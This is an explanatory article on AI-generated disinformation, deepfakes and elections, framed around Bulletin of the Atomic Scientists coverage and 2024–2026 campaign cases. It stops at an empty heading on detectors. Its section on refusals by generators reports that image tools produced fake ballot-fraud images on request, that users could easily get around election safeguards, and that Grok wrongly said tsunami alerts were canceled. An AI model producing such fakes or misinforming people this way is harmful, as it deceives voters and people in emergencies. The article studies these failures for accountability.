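# Jessica McKenzie's Bulletin articles on AI-generated disinformation, deepfakes and elections

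## McKenzie's work at the Bulletin and what she has written on synthetic media

Jessica McKenzie is an editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit newsroom in Chicago that covers nuclear risk, climate change and new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI). She joined in 2021 to run its climate coverage. Since then, the Bulletin has published a good deal on AI-made images and recordings, false information in emergencies, and how both might affect elections. No article on those subjects has a confirmed McKenzie byline. She may have written one, but without a headline, date or text, there is no basis for attributing a view on deepfakes or elections to her. The Bulletin articles with clear bylines are by her colleagues and outside contributors.

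Before covering climate, McKenzie was managing editor of Civicist, a news site about civic technology (roughly, software for government and public participation), and in 2018 she completed Columbia University's Lede Program in data journalism, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Jessica McKenzie* page. She joined the Bulletin on October 18, 2021, to oversee its climate change coverage (Ahmed, 2021, *McKenzie joins the Bulletin as associate editor*). She had been freelancing for National Geographic, The New York Times and Grist. At the Bulletin, she writes and edits stories about climate change and the environment, according to IRMA's *Jessica McKenzie*, a short biography for a magazine awards jury.

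The pieces that are certainly hers fit that description. In June 2023, when wildfire smoke settled over New York and other US cities, she reported that unhealthy air had affected more than 100 million people within a week. She wrote that smoke was becoming "at least a semi-regular hazard for more Americans", a line the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) quoted in its newsletter. In December 2025, by then climate editor, she named "attacks on science and expertise" as one of the year's defining themes, qualifying the claim with "at least as far as climate goes" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025).

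The December piece comes closest to disinformation, but it is still not very close, because a government can attack science by cutting budgets or dismissing researchers without fabricating images to mislead voters. McKenzie's beat does overlap with AI fakery in coverage of weather disasters. The Bulletin article on that subject, Ethan Beaty's *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (2025), lists AI-generated scenes from the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, the Texas Hill Country floods that July, and Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. If McKenzie has written about synthetic images, a story of that kind is a reasonable guess, but only a guess.

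### The basic terms

Generative AI is software that learns from large collections of examples and produces new text, images, audio or video from a prompt. Synthetic media are images, audio or video made or altered with generative AI, whether or not the aim was to deceive. A deepfake is a type of synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do in that form.

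A deepfake can alter a photograph of a real event. In early 2026 the White House's X account posted a picture of a woman named Levy Armstrong in handcuffs, sobbing, as federal agents led her away. The post called her a "far left agitator". In the original photograph she is composed and holds her head high; someone had used AI to add the tears. The Genetic Literacy Project's *AI-generated images are becoming a tool of government disinformation* (2026) counts it as the fourteenth AI-generated post from the account since Donald Trump's second term began. Such an edit is hard to catch partly because the arrest was real, so a reader who checks whether it happened will find that it did.

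Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads with intent to deceive, and misinformation is the same material spread without that intent. One file can be both, depending on who is sharing it. On July 29, 2025, after a powerful earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast, AI-generated videos of enormous waves drew millions of views while real tsunami alerts were going out. Someone who made such a clip to earn advertising money and presented it as real footage was spreading disinformation, while a frightened viewer who forwarded it was spreading misinformation. Grok, the chatbot built into X, generated replies wrongly stating that the alerts had been canceled, and "intent" hardly applies to that kind of error. Beaty uses "misinformation" for all of these cases, which is sensible because nobody can tell the motive behind most posts.

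The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, which is possible because people know that fakes exist. The usual example is a politician who dismisses a real recording of misconduct. In 2024 Trump falsely said that pictures of the crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies were AI-generated. The definition covers both cases, though the Atlantic Council (2024) pointed out that Trump's was slightly different because he was denying evidence of an opponent's popularity rather than escaping an accusation.

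Beaty uses the term more broadly. In his account, the public as a whole becomes more willing to disbelieve, so people hesitate when a genuine warning arrives, whether or not any liar profits. The first use calls for evidence of what politicians gain by falsely calling something fake, while Beaty's calls for evidence of whether ordinary people become slower to trust what is true. An argument that switches between the two can make a finding about the first look like support for the second.

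### Why a magazine about nuclear risk covers disinformation

The Bulletin dates its founding to December 10, 1945, four months after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It publishes a free website and a bimonthly magazine, and is best known for the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight represents a human-made catastrophe. The clock stood at 89 seconds to midnight through the end of 2025. According to The Good Beginning's charity directory profile, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the Bulletin's three subjects are linked by the idea that people can control these dangers because they created them.

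The Bulletin treats disinformation as something that makes the three subjects worse, rather than as a subject of its own. The clearest version of that argument is about nuclear escalation. In a March 2026 issue on disinformation, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argued that fabricated accounts of an event are now quick to make, and that there can be too many of them for anyone to sort true from false in time. Herb Lin, an analyst and former member of the Bulletin's Science and Security Board, applied this to nuclear command and control, the people and systems through which a government decides whether to use nuclear weapons. He argued that false reports pile up faster than analysts can check them, while the time for a decision shrinks. Leaders may then act on a false picture of events, in a system that already has human and institutional weak points.

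Lin worked this out in three hypothetical scenarios, so it is a forecast, not a record of real events. The nearest real case in the Bulletin is the standoff between India and Pakistan in May 2025, when social media filled with AI-produced satellite images, invented footage of strikes, and a fake audio clip in which a Pakistani commander declared a nuclear alert. Beaty writes that the posts had the potential to raise the risk of escalation before fact-checkers debunked them. He is right to say only "potential". Lin's argument is about decisions, and although the fakes reached the public, Beaty reports no decision by either government that depended on a fake.

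Andrew Facini made a related argument in November 2025 about the public's side of a nuclear crisis. As quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disasters in a post-truth world* (2025), he worries that when a government loses the practical capacity to respond, and the institutions responsible for responding lose their credibility, people look elsewhere for critical information, even without the distortions of social media. On this view, AI worsens an existing weakness that would remain even if a tool caught every fake.

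### What the Bulletin has published on AI and elections

The Bulletin's main effort on elections was its September 2024 magazine, published two months before the US presidential vote. John Mecklin, the editor-in-chief, and Dan Drollette Jr. introduced it as a contribution to "securing elections, democracy, and the information ecosystem", to quote the headline (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Two of its interviews deal directly with AI and voting.

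Thomas Gaulkin interviewed Jibran Ilyas, a US-based volunteer in Pakistan's 2024 election campaign. Ilyas worked for the party of Imran Khan, the former prime minister, who was in prison and could not speak at rallies. The campaign released speeches in an AI-generated copy of Khan's voice and told listeners that software had produced it. These recordings are deepfakes under the definition above, because Khan never spoke the words aloud, but the campaign's openness about them shows that a deepfake isn't always disinformation. According to the headline, Ilyas used AI "to help swing Pakistan's elections". As an organizer, he can explain how and why the campaign made the recordings, but his account is much weaker evidence that they changed votes, because he can't know how the election would have gone without them.

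Dawn Stover interviewed Lawrence Norden, vice president for elections and government at the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, about US election security. More recently, in August 2026, Norden spoke with Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, just after the center had published a brief on whether AI fights or fuels election disinformation. Norden said that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of election misinformation, and that false conspiracy theories with AI-made support are part of the cause. Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, added that millions of people now use chatbots both to look up election information and to create it.

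Both remarks widen the subject beyond the single fake video of a candidate. A threat against a county clerk does harm even if no voter changes sides. A voter who asks a chatbot where to vote can get a wrong answer that nobody else sees, so fact-checkers have no viral post to find. Annie Newport and Nina Jankowicz describe a deliberate version of this second problem in an article on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *large language models* page. They write about Russian networks that flood the internet with propaganda to corrupt AI chatbots. The networks target the material chatbots draw their answers from, so voters can be affected without ever visiting a propaganda site.

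Some of the Bulletin's coverage was reassuring. In October 2024 Abi Olvera, an editorial fellow, published "Don't panic: AI can strengthen democracy too". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *artificial intelligence* page lists it next to Ali Nouri's "On November 5, AI is also on the ballot", and the two headlines suggest the range of opinion in the weeks before the vote. Olvera's advice has held up for 2024, where *Don't Panic Yet*, a later review of the evidence, argues that older sources of influence overshadowed generative AI. But she did not offer general reassurance. "No one is certain how AI might ultimately influence the world," she wrote in a later call for more varied research into AI's risks and benefits, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Introduction* (2025) to its coverage of disruptive technology quotes. The same introduction describes AI-generated images and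 text as unavoidable online and easier than ever to distribute at scale. That does not contradict the review, because the amount of synthetic material in circulation can grow very fast while its effect on what people do stays small.

### The remedies that Bulletin contributors proposed

Beaty offers the most detailed proposals, which rest on a claim about timing. He cites a 2018 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which false news on Twitter reached people up to six times faster than accurate reports and drew 70 percent more retweets. He adds that half of the engagement with a viral post can arrive in under two hours, before most checks are complete. The MIT study supports his conclusion that a correction published the next morning misses most of its audience, but it predates consumer generative AI, so it can't show whether AI fakes spread faster than older kinds.

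Most of his proposals therefore act before or during the spread of a fake:

- Platforms and emergency managers would "prebunk", meaning that they would show people the common types of fake before the season in which those fakes appear.
- In an emergency, platforms would switch to a crisis mode. They would slow the spread of posts about the hazard in the affected region, put official alerts at the top of searches and feeds, and require a click through to unverified content before a user could repost it. The European Union's Digital Services Act already has a crisis mechanism for the largest platforms.
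- Platforms would display provenance data, the information attached to a file that records where it came from and how someone edited it, and public agencies would publish images that carry it.
- Platforms would suspend revenue sharing on fast-spreading, unverified posts, and could send the money to emergency services and local newsrooms instead.
- Posts that spread past a set threshold would go into a priority queue for moderators, and platforms would notify accounts that had already seen a false one.
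- Authorities would announce the all-clear as deliberately as the original warning.

As Beaty says, none of these measures needs new detection software, which is a real advantage. But he designed them for disasters, and prebunking is the only one he explicitly extends to elections. The others fit elections less well. A flood has a beginning and an end, and most people will usually accept an agency's word on the water level, but a campaign runs for months and no agency has that standing on what a candidate said or did. Putting official information at the top of the feed also assumes that officials are honest. Beaty notes that government channels have posted AI misinformation in recent wars, sometimes on purpose. The altered picture of Levy Armstrong came from the White House, and a crisis mode that favored official accounts would have put a picture like that at the top of the feed.

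Another article in the Bulletin's magazine, *What happens when seeing is no longer believing* (2025), identifies two converging trends: people increasingly choose content they already agree with, and anyone can now generate realistic recordings, photographs and documents of things that never happened. Together these threaten public deliberation, which depends on shared facts. The article proposes judging evidence by the track record of whoever vouches for it, an old practice that modern technology can support. This suits elections better than a crisis mode does, because no official body has to decide what is genuine. The first trend makes this approach difficult, however, because voters who choose sources they agree with will probably choose whom to trust in the same way. A signature proving that a video came from a particular newsroom does little to convince a viewer who has already decided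 that the newsroom lies.

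## How political deepfakes are made, spread and believed

A fake video affects an election only if someone makes it, it reaches people, they believe it (or react to it anyway), and some of them change an attitude or a vote. Generative AI has made fake videos very cheap to produce, but researchers disagree about how much it has affected the other steps.

One video illustrates all four steps. On October 17, 2025, in the third week of a US government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the campaign arm of Senate Republicans, posted a 30-second ad on X and YouTube. In it, an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, repeats "Every day gets better for us" and grins. A narrator then says that the shutdown is making things worse across the country and that Democrats love it. Schumer had said the sentence to the politics site Punchbowl News, but according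 to NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025), Punchbowl's October 9 article contained only text, so the committee used AI to invent the footage.

### Making it

Until recently, faking a recording required skill with editing software, and often a second language if the target was abroad. AI tools have lowered both barriers, as Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler wrote for the Munich Security Conference (2024). The Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026, and again that October. The chatbots consistently challenged election conspiracy theories, but some still produced fake election images on request despite company safeguards, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*.

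The committee still had to find a damaging sentence, which is ordinary opposition research. It also left out what Schumer told Punchbowl next, that Democrats had prepared for a fight over health care and that Republicans had expected to "threaten us, bamboozle us" into giving way. The full remark is about bargaining position, but the cropped version sounds like pleasure at a shutdown. Campaigns could crop quotations long before AI, and the software added a grinning face to go with the words. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that the committee could have laid the quotation over a picture of Schumer, as ads often do.

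The NRSC used the method again in March 2026 against James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas. In the ad, which runs for nearly a minute and a half, a fake Talarico reads his old tweets aloud, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico's words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026). Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes a passage in which the fake Talarico calls radicalized white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat and adds "So true. So true". An outside group, Citizens for Sanity, then posted six AI ads about him in several days. PolitiFact describes an invented scene in one of them, in which he proclaims that Jesus was "a radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past him.

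The altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney, required even less fabrication, because it was a real photograph with tears added. According to Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem's account had already posted the original when the White House posted its version in January 2026. Anyone could therefore compare the two. The Schumer video is harder to check because it has no such original, and a viewer who looks up the quotation will find that it is real.

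Felix Simon and Sacha Altay doubt that cheaper production matters much. In *Don't Panic Yet*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in July 2025, they point out that election misinformation was already easy to make by taking a photograph out of context, slowing down a video, or just saying something false. That is right about most misinformation, but none of those older tricks would have produced footage of Schumer speaking a line that existed only in print.

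### Getting it in front of people

Simon and Altay see attention as the main bottleneck. A fake has to compete with news, entertainment and every other campaign message, and people have no more hours in the day than before. AI can help a fake compete in some ways. The Munich Security Conference analysis notes that AI-run bot accounts are cheaper and less conspicuous than older ones, and that operators can hide a deceptive story on a website full of harmless AI-written articles. But these accounts may still have no readers, however often they post.

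One way to reach readers is to place fabricated stories in news outlets that already have an audience. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped an effort by Iranian operatives to place almost 100 such stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Ahmed writes that the operatives had used ChatGPT to write the stories and create the reporters, and that legitimate outlets published some of the stories.

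Outrage also helps deepfakes spread. Reporters, including some at right-leaning publications, criticized the Schumer video on social media, and each post told more people that the video existed. Joanna Rodriguez, the NRSC's communications director, answered on X: "Adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose." Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, was franker when he discussed the White House's posts with Huamani, saying that a fierce reaction is all the better because it helps a post go viral.

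Campaigns can also pay to spread AI-made content, as they did in the 2026 midterms. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, with about $20 million spent on them. By early September, it had found at least 164, with just under $80 million spent, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Spending had passed $137 million by late October, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). After the vote, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported a final figure from Poynter, a journalism institute, and put it at more than 3,000 times the 2024 level.

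That multiple looks more dramatic than it should. Shuham (2026) reports in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* that the 2024 baseline was an estimate of only $50,000. The Wesleyan researchers find AI ads through disclaimers, news reports and their own coders, and they say they undercount. They probably missed fewer ads in 2026, when many more reporters were looking. The growth was still enormous, though $187 million is small next to the more than $15 billion that the whole 2024 cycle cost.

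These sums are also the cost of airing the ads, not making them. Generative AI may have saved a campaign the cost of a film crew, but it did not change the price of airtime.

In September, Republican candidates and pro-Republican groups accounted for 80 percent of the ads the Wesleyan Media Project had identified and 83 percent of the money spent on them. The Democratic side accounted for 11 percent of the ads and 14 percent of the money. Deck gives the Republican share of ads after the vote as 90 percent. Republicans were also targets. According to the television station KEYT, Attorney General Ken Paxton's campaign ran an attack ad in the Texas primary that showed a fake John Cornyn, the Republican senator he was challenging, dancing happily. Democrats used the technology in the Texas primaries too.

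### Being believed

The Schumer video carried a label, unlike most of the AI ads on the Wesleyan list in September. Of the ads on that list, 69 percent had no disclaimer about AI, and the ads without one accounted for 78 percent of the spending. The NRSC put "AI GENERATED" in small letters in the bottom right corner of the video, next to its transparent logo, and the YouTube version also has a notice about altered or synthetic content. Farid thought people scrolling through their feeds would hardly notice the corner text.

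Rodriguez defended the ad on different grounds. "These are Chuck Schumer's own words," she told NPR, and the video let voters "see and hear how proud he is of his shutdown." The words are his, but the committee added the pride, because the published article has no tone of voice. A viewer could think that Schumer said the sentence, that he said it to a camera with a grin, and that he enjoys the damage. Even a label that everyone reads corrects only the belief about the camera. A critic of the Talarico ad similarly told KEYT that even if the tweets are real, watching the candidate read them "lands differently".

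How well people spot fakes in general is disputed. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. On average, participants were good at recognizing false news, and they distrusted true news more often than they believed false news. But Carr and Köhler wrote that people are relatively bad at detecting online falsehoods, including AI-generated ones, and overestimate their ability to do so. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks viral AI videos, believes most viewers can't tell whether what they are watching is fake.

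These judgments probably concern different tasks. People reading a news story can ask whether it sounds plausible and who published it, but they have much less to go on when watching ten seconds of realistic, unsourced video with the sound off. A fake like the one of Schumer is even harder to judge because it fits with what he actually said.

A video's source seems to matter more than its picture quality. For example, Simon and Altay argue that a poor phone video shared by the BBC would have far more impact than a polished one from an average user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. They argue that generative AI can improve a video but can hardly make the person posting it more trustworthy.

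This is normally reassuring, but not in the case of the Levy Armstrong picture, because the account that posted it already had the authority of a government. Viewers know that the NRSC exists to defeat Democrats and can discount its ads, whereas a photograph of an arrest from the White House looks like a record of what happened. Michael Spikes, who researches news media literacy at Northwestern University, told Huamani that a government has a responsibility to be accurate, and called the erosion of trust in it "a real loss".

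Kaelan Dorr, the White House's deputy communications director, responded to the criticism by writing that the "memes will continue", and Abigail Jackson, a deputy press secretary, shared a post mocking the critics. David Rand, who teaches information science at Cornell, thought that calling the picture a meme was an attempt to pass it off as a joke, like the administration's earlier cartoons, but he found this picture's purpose "much more ambiguous". Henry argued in its defense that people who spend their lives online would recognize it as a meme at once. But he added that grandparents might not, and the picture would misinform anyone who took it for a photograph.

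### Changing a vote

Even people who believe the Schumer video is real may not change their minds. Those who dislike him have one more reason to, while his supporters can discount it as an ad from the other party. *Don't Panic Yet* cites an experiment that found a similar partisan split, in which hearing Donald Trump's false statements again made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely.

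Large experiments have found that ordinary political advertising has weak effects. Kalla and Broockman (2017), as Simon and Altay summarize them, pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. Kalla and Broockman's nine new experiments also averaged zero. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months and found small effects on turnout. Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political ads from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarization or how people felt about the candidates.

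None of these experiments tested deepfakes. They give a sensible starting expectation for what a deepfake ad can do, but they can't rule out that invented footage works better than an ordinary ad. The right test for the Schumer case would be to show some voters the NRSC's video and others the version Farid suggested, with the same quotation over a still photograph. Any difference between the groups would be the effect of the fake footage. The nearest evidence from 2026 is weaker. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that consumers were more likely to prefer ads made by people, but an attack ad can work without being liked, so this is weak evidence about how people vote.

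Chatbots have done better in persuasion experiments. In the studies that Simon and Altay review, conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories, worry about the HPV vaccine and prejudice toward undocumented immigrants. The chatbots seem to work by offering facts and answering each person's objections. In one experiment (Costello et al., 2024), the chatbot greatly reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in true ones, such as the CIA's secret MK Ultra program. That suggests it is easier to persuade people of claims the evidence supports, although a chatbot can also select true facts that favor a dubious position.

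These results aren't evidence about deepfakes, because a fake video of Schumer doesn't answer anyone's objections. They don't carry over directly to elections either, because the researchers paid participants to have the conversation, and a campaign has to find a way to start one. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that AI could match human persuaders per person when people had no choice about hearing the message, but that reaching people was expensive and the available audiences were small. They concluded that traditional campaign methods were much easier to scale up.

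That limit may not last. In a 2024 survey, only 7 percent of people used generative AI for news and information about politics, but millions now ask chatbots about elections, often starting the conversation themselves. Carr and Köhler expected the bigger danger to come from "companion" chatbots, which imitate a personality and build a relationship with the user, because people find disinformation more persuasive when it comes from someone they trust.

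### The forecasts for 2024

More than 60 countries held elections in 2024, and many people expected AI to do serious damage. Věra Jourová, a vice president of the European Commission, compared AI disinformation to an "atomic bomb". One journalist warned of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". In a survey of AI researchers, 86 percent were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information.

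Some forecasts were more careful. A Brookings article from before the vote compared fakes to lottery tickets, since with enough of them one will eventually win. It also said that nobody had properly tested whether AI fakes would be as widespread and persuasive as the argument assumed. Farid made a forecast that was almost impossible to get wrong, writing that AI misinformation would "definitely" affect the US election but that nobody knew how much (Farid and McIsaac (2024), in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*).

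The large effects didn't appear. In January 2024, up to 25,000 New Hampshire voters got calls in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the Democratic primary, but the deception was quickly exposed. Deepfake videos before Taiwan's election promoted a "secret history" of the outgoing leader, Tsai Ing-wen, and debunkers exposed those too. In France, far-right campaigners used AI images of migrants arriving on the coast. The most worrying case came from Slovakia in late 2023. Days before the election, a fake recording surfaced in which the leader of the Progressive Slovakia party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The party unexpectedly lost, and Carr and Köhler say the recording's role is uncertain.

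Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain looked at more than 100 national elections since 2023 and found AI interference in 19. They saw no clear sign that results differed from what polls had predicted, Government Technology reported. The study came out in May 2024, so it did not cover the US election or several others later that year. Comparing results with polls also cannot reveal a swing smaller than the polls' own error, which can be enough to decide a close race.

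The counts are unreliable. A few months before the US vote, Brookings compared its own database of AI election content with others and found that four of them held fewer than 100 examples each. A Purdue University team with a wider scope had just under 500, going back to 2017. Researchers also tend to miss what people send each other privately. A trader in Jaipur, India, for example, told NPR (2024) that his friends had forwarded him AI-generated memes.

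The two main reviews agree that AI had little effect in 2024 but explain this differently. *Don't Panic Yet* points to party loyalty, scarce attention, the weakness of mass persuasion, and people who consume misinformation mostly seeking it out, all of which change slowly. Carr and Köhler accept that voting habits helped, but they also credit new laws and company rules, the caution of professional campaigners, and technology that wasn't yet good enough to replace conventional fakes. On their account, AI could have more effect in later elections as soon as campaigns became less cautious and the tools improved.

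By 2026 both had happened, at least on the Republican side, which makes the midterms a better test of the two explanations than 2024 was. So far the evidence is about spending. The $187 million shows that campaigns thought the ads were worth buying, but not whether the ads won votes, and campaigns have long spent heavily on advertising that experiments find barely works. The ads may even have lost votes. Democrats bet that voters would resent them. Talarico answered with an ad in which he walks among television sets playing the attacks and says he doesn't need AI because "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". Another of his ads carried the line "Made by humans, not AI", Shuham reported. Separating any effect of the fakes from the candidates, the issues and the rest of the spending would take an experiment or very detailed data on who saw what.

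### Lost trust and the liar's dividend

Several critics think counting votes misses the main harm. One person NPR interviewed after the 2024 elections described "a general polluting of the information ecosystem where people just started to give up". Nate Persily, who co-directs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, said in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that the public relies less and less on elite institutions to sort truth from falsehood, and that AI makes this worse. Carr and Köhler also raise the possibility that people will turn away from political information altogether, and point out that mediocre AI content could cause this without fooling anyone.

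In a Marist University survey in March 2026, 85 percent of Americans thought AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). This is good evidence that people are worried, but it doesn't show whether they have stopped believing true reports. The 40-country meta-analysis addresses that more directly. It found that people are too skeptical of true news, but it doesn't show that AI caused the skepticism, and falling trust in the press is an older problem. Simon and Altay suggest that a flood of AI content could increase demand for authentic material, and surveys find that people often turn to mainstream outlets despite low trust in them.

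The liar's dividend has clearer examples. In India, a candidate claimed that a recording of him criticizing his own party was a deepfake, but independent fact-checkers found it was authentic. After Biden withdrew from the 2024 race, people spread false claims that his Oval Office address was a deepfake, which cast doubt on his health. People who called the photographs of Kamala Harris's crowd fake pointed to the missing reflection on the side of her plane. The plane was angled away from the crowd, as the Atlantic Council explained, and thousands of people had been there.

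The Harris claim was easy to refute because there were so many witnesses. The Indian recording had no crowd of witnesses, so the public had to trust the fact-checkers, and a denial is most likely to work in that situation. All three cases show that people make such claims, but not how much support a politician gains from one. Measuring that would require comparing voters who heard the denial with similar voters who didn't.

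The Schumer video could also have an effect of this kind, and it might not help the people who made it. Farid warned that leaders who post deceptive deepfakes give the public good reason to question their genuine posts. Deepfakes may also help their targets. If a damaging but real recording of Schumer appeared, he could truthfully cite the NRSC's ad as proof that his opponents fabricate footage of him.

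## Platform rules, detection and law

A company can refuse to generate a fake, mark it as AI-made, detect it later or slow its spread. Legislators can require any of these steps, or punish the person who posts the fake. No article with a confirmed McKenzie byline discusses these remedies. The evidence on them comes mostly from tests and court cases since 2024.

### Refusals by the generator

In 2024 Google and OpenAI did not allow AI images of public figures, but safeguards across the industry did not always work. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reported in *Fake Image Factories* that four popular generators produced election disinformation in 41 percent of 160 test runs. Some companies have since relaxed their rules.

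CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports an October 2025 test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked six AI generators to show fifteen politicians, technology executives and other well-known people at a protest. Grok allowed all fifteen, and Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT allowed about half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York. Gemini had been one of the strictest tools in the center's testing, but it had just begun to allow realistic pictures of people such as Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Sora, OpenAI's video app, made videos only of people who had opted in, but a detection company made deepfakes with it within a day of its release.

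OpenAI said it treated its two products differently because very realistic video and audio raise bigger concerns about deception. On still images, its former head of model behavior, Joanne Jang, had written that AI lab employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. Public figures can opt out by filling out a form.

A picture of a politician at a protest can be satirical or simply harmless, so the Tow Center's test measured whose face a company will let people use rather than whether it blocks lies about voting. The Brennan Center's 2026 study came closer to testing the latter, because its researchers asked for images that would support familiar false claims about elections. Ahmed writes that every tool produced some convincing ones, including a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box and a memo on federal letterhead about millions of ineligible voters. Norden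 told Hendrix that the tools often added persuasive details nobody had requested, such as government seals. The finding that every tool sometimes failed doesn't show how often each one did, so it can't be compared with the 41 percent from 2024 to show a trend.

The researchers used the same prompts in the October 2026 rerun, so the results can be compared over time. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real improvement at only one of the companies behind six image generators. ChatGPT answered the election fraud prompts with cartoons, whereas in the spring it had occasionally produced realistic fakes. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images. Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text. Norden and Harris (2026), in *The Second AI Election*, also reported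 that tests of six popular models showed that people can easily get around their election safeguards. Norden also co-wrote the Brennan Center study, so this shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

The change at ChatGPT is encouraging, because a cartoon of ballot fraud can still make a political point and nobody will mistake it for evidence. Other fixes look weaker. When asked to show someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway generated the scene with ordinary mail instead, which leaves the user with most of a fake. A company's refusal also covers only its own tools. Someone with a little technical skill can run an open model on a home computer, where no company reviews the request. Refusals probably work best against casual users, who are also the least likely to have an audience.

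The chatbots did better with text, because they kept disputing election conspiracy theories even when questioned repeatedly. But half of their responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and such errors matter more when a voter only wants to know where to vote. OpenAI has since connected ChatGPT to Democracy Works, a group that compiles voting rules with state and local officials, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

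### Provenance data and labels

Provenance data usually sits in a file's metadata, which doesn't appear in the picture. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera or generator that follows the standard records which tool made the file, computes a short fingerprint of the content, and signs this information with a cryptographic key. Editing software can add each later change. A platform that receives the file recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature. If the fingerprint matches and the signature is valid, the platform can show users a label based on the provenance data. If someone changed the picture without updating that data, the fingerprints won't match.

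The provenance record is easy to lose, because a screenshot is a new file with no history and many apps strip out metadata when they compress an upload. Companies therefore also use watermarks, either a visible logo or a faint pattern in the pixels that software can read. A hidden pattern can survive a screenshot, but often only the company that put it there can read it. A spokesperson for Reality Defender, a detection company, told CJR that such markers are important but often can't settle whether someone has manipulated a file. Missing provenance data proves very little either way, because most genuine photographs have none.

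California has built a policy on this technology. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a plan to label all AI content "fake", label a significant share of real content "real", and display the labels prominently online. The state's AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026. Large AI developers must now attach machine-readable disclosures to what their tools produce, add visible ones in many cases, and give users a detection tool, Compliance Week reports. An amendment adds duties for large online platforms and camera makers, according to Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025). It gave the platforms until January 2027, so California did not yet require them to show the marks during the midterms, although developers already had to mark their images.

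The law also doesn't require a format that other companies' tools can read. Norden gives the example of Gemini, which marks its own images and has its own detector, but ChatGPT can't necessarily read the mark. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots still weren't looking for the labels after the law took effect. Gemini was the exception after August. It checked the metadata, did better at identifying AI images, and told users that the metadata was only one piece of evidence. In the original tests, some chatbots had credited AI images to real photographers.

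Even if the mark survives and the platform shows a label, the label may make viewers doubt content that is true. Altay, who co-wrote *Don't Panic Yet*, and Fabrizio Gilardi tested labels on news headlines with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Their 2024 paper, *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, found that the label made people rate headlines as less accurate and less willing to share them, whether or not the headlines were true. The effect was about a third as large as that of a label reading "false". Viewers therefore seem to treat "AI-generated" as a mild warning about truth, which is unfair to Imran Khan's openly synthetic speeches and too weak for an invented confession.

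Labels can also affect how people judge unlabelled items. Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that when some false headlines carried warnings, people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate. Both experiments used headlines, and video may work differently. If the result carries over, patchy labelling of AI ads, as in the midterms, could make the unlabelled ones more believable.

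### Detectors

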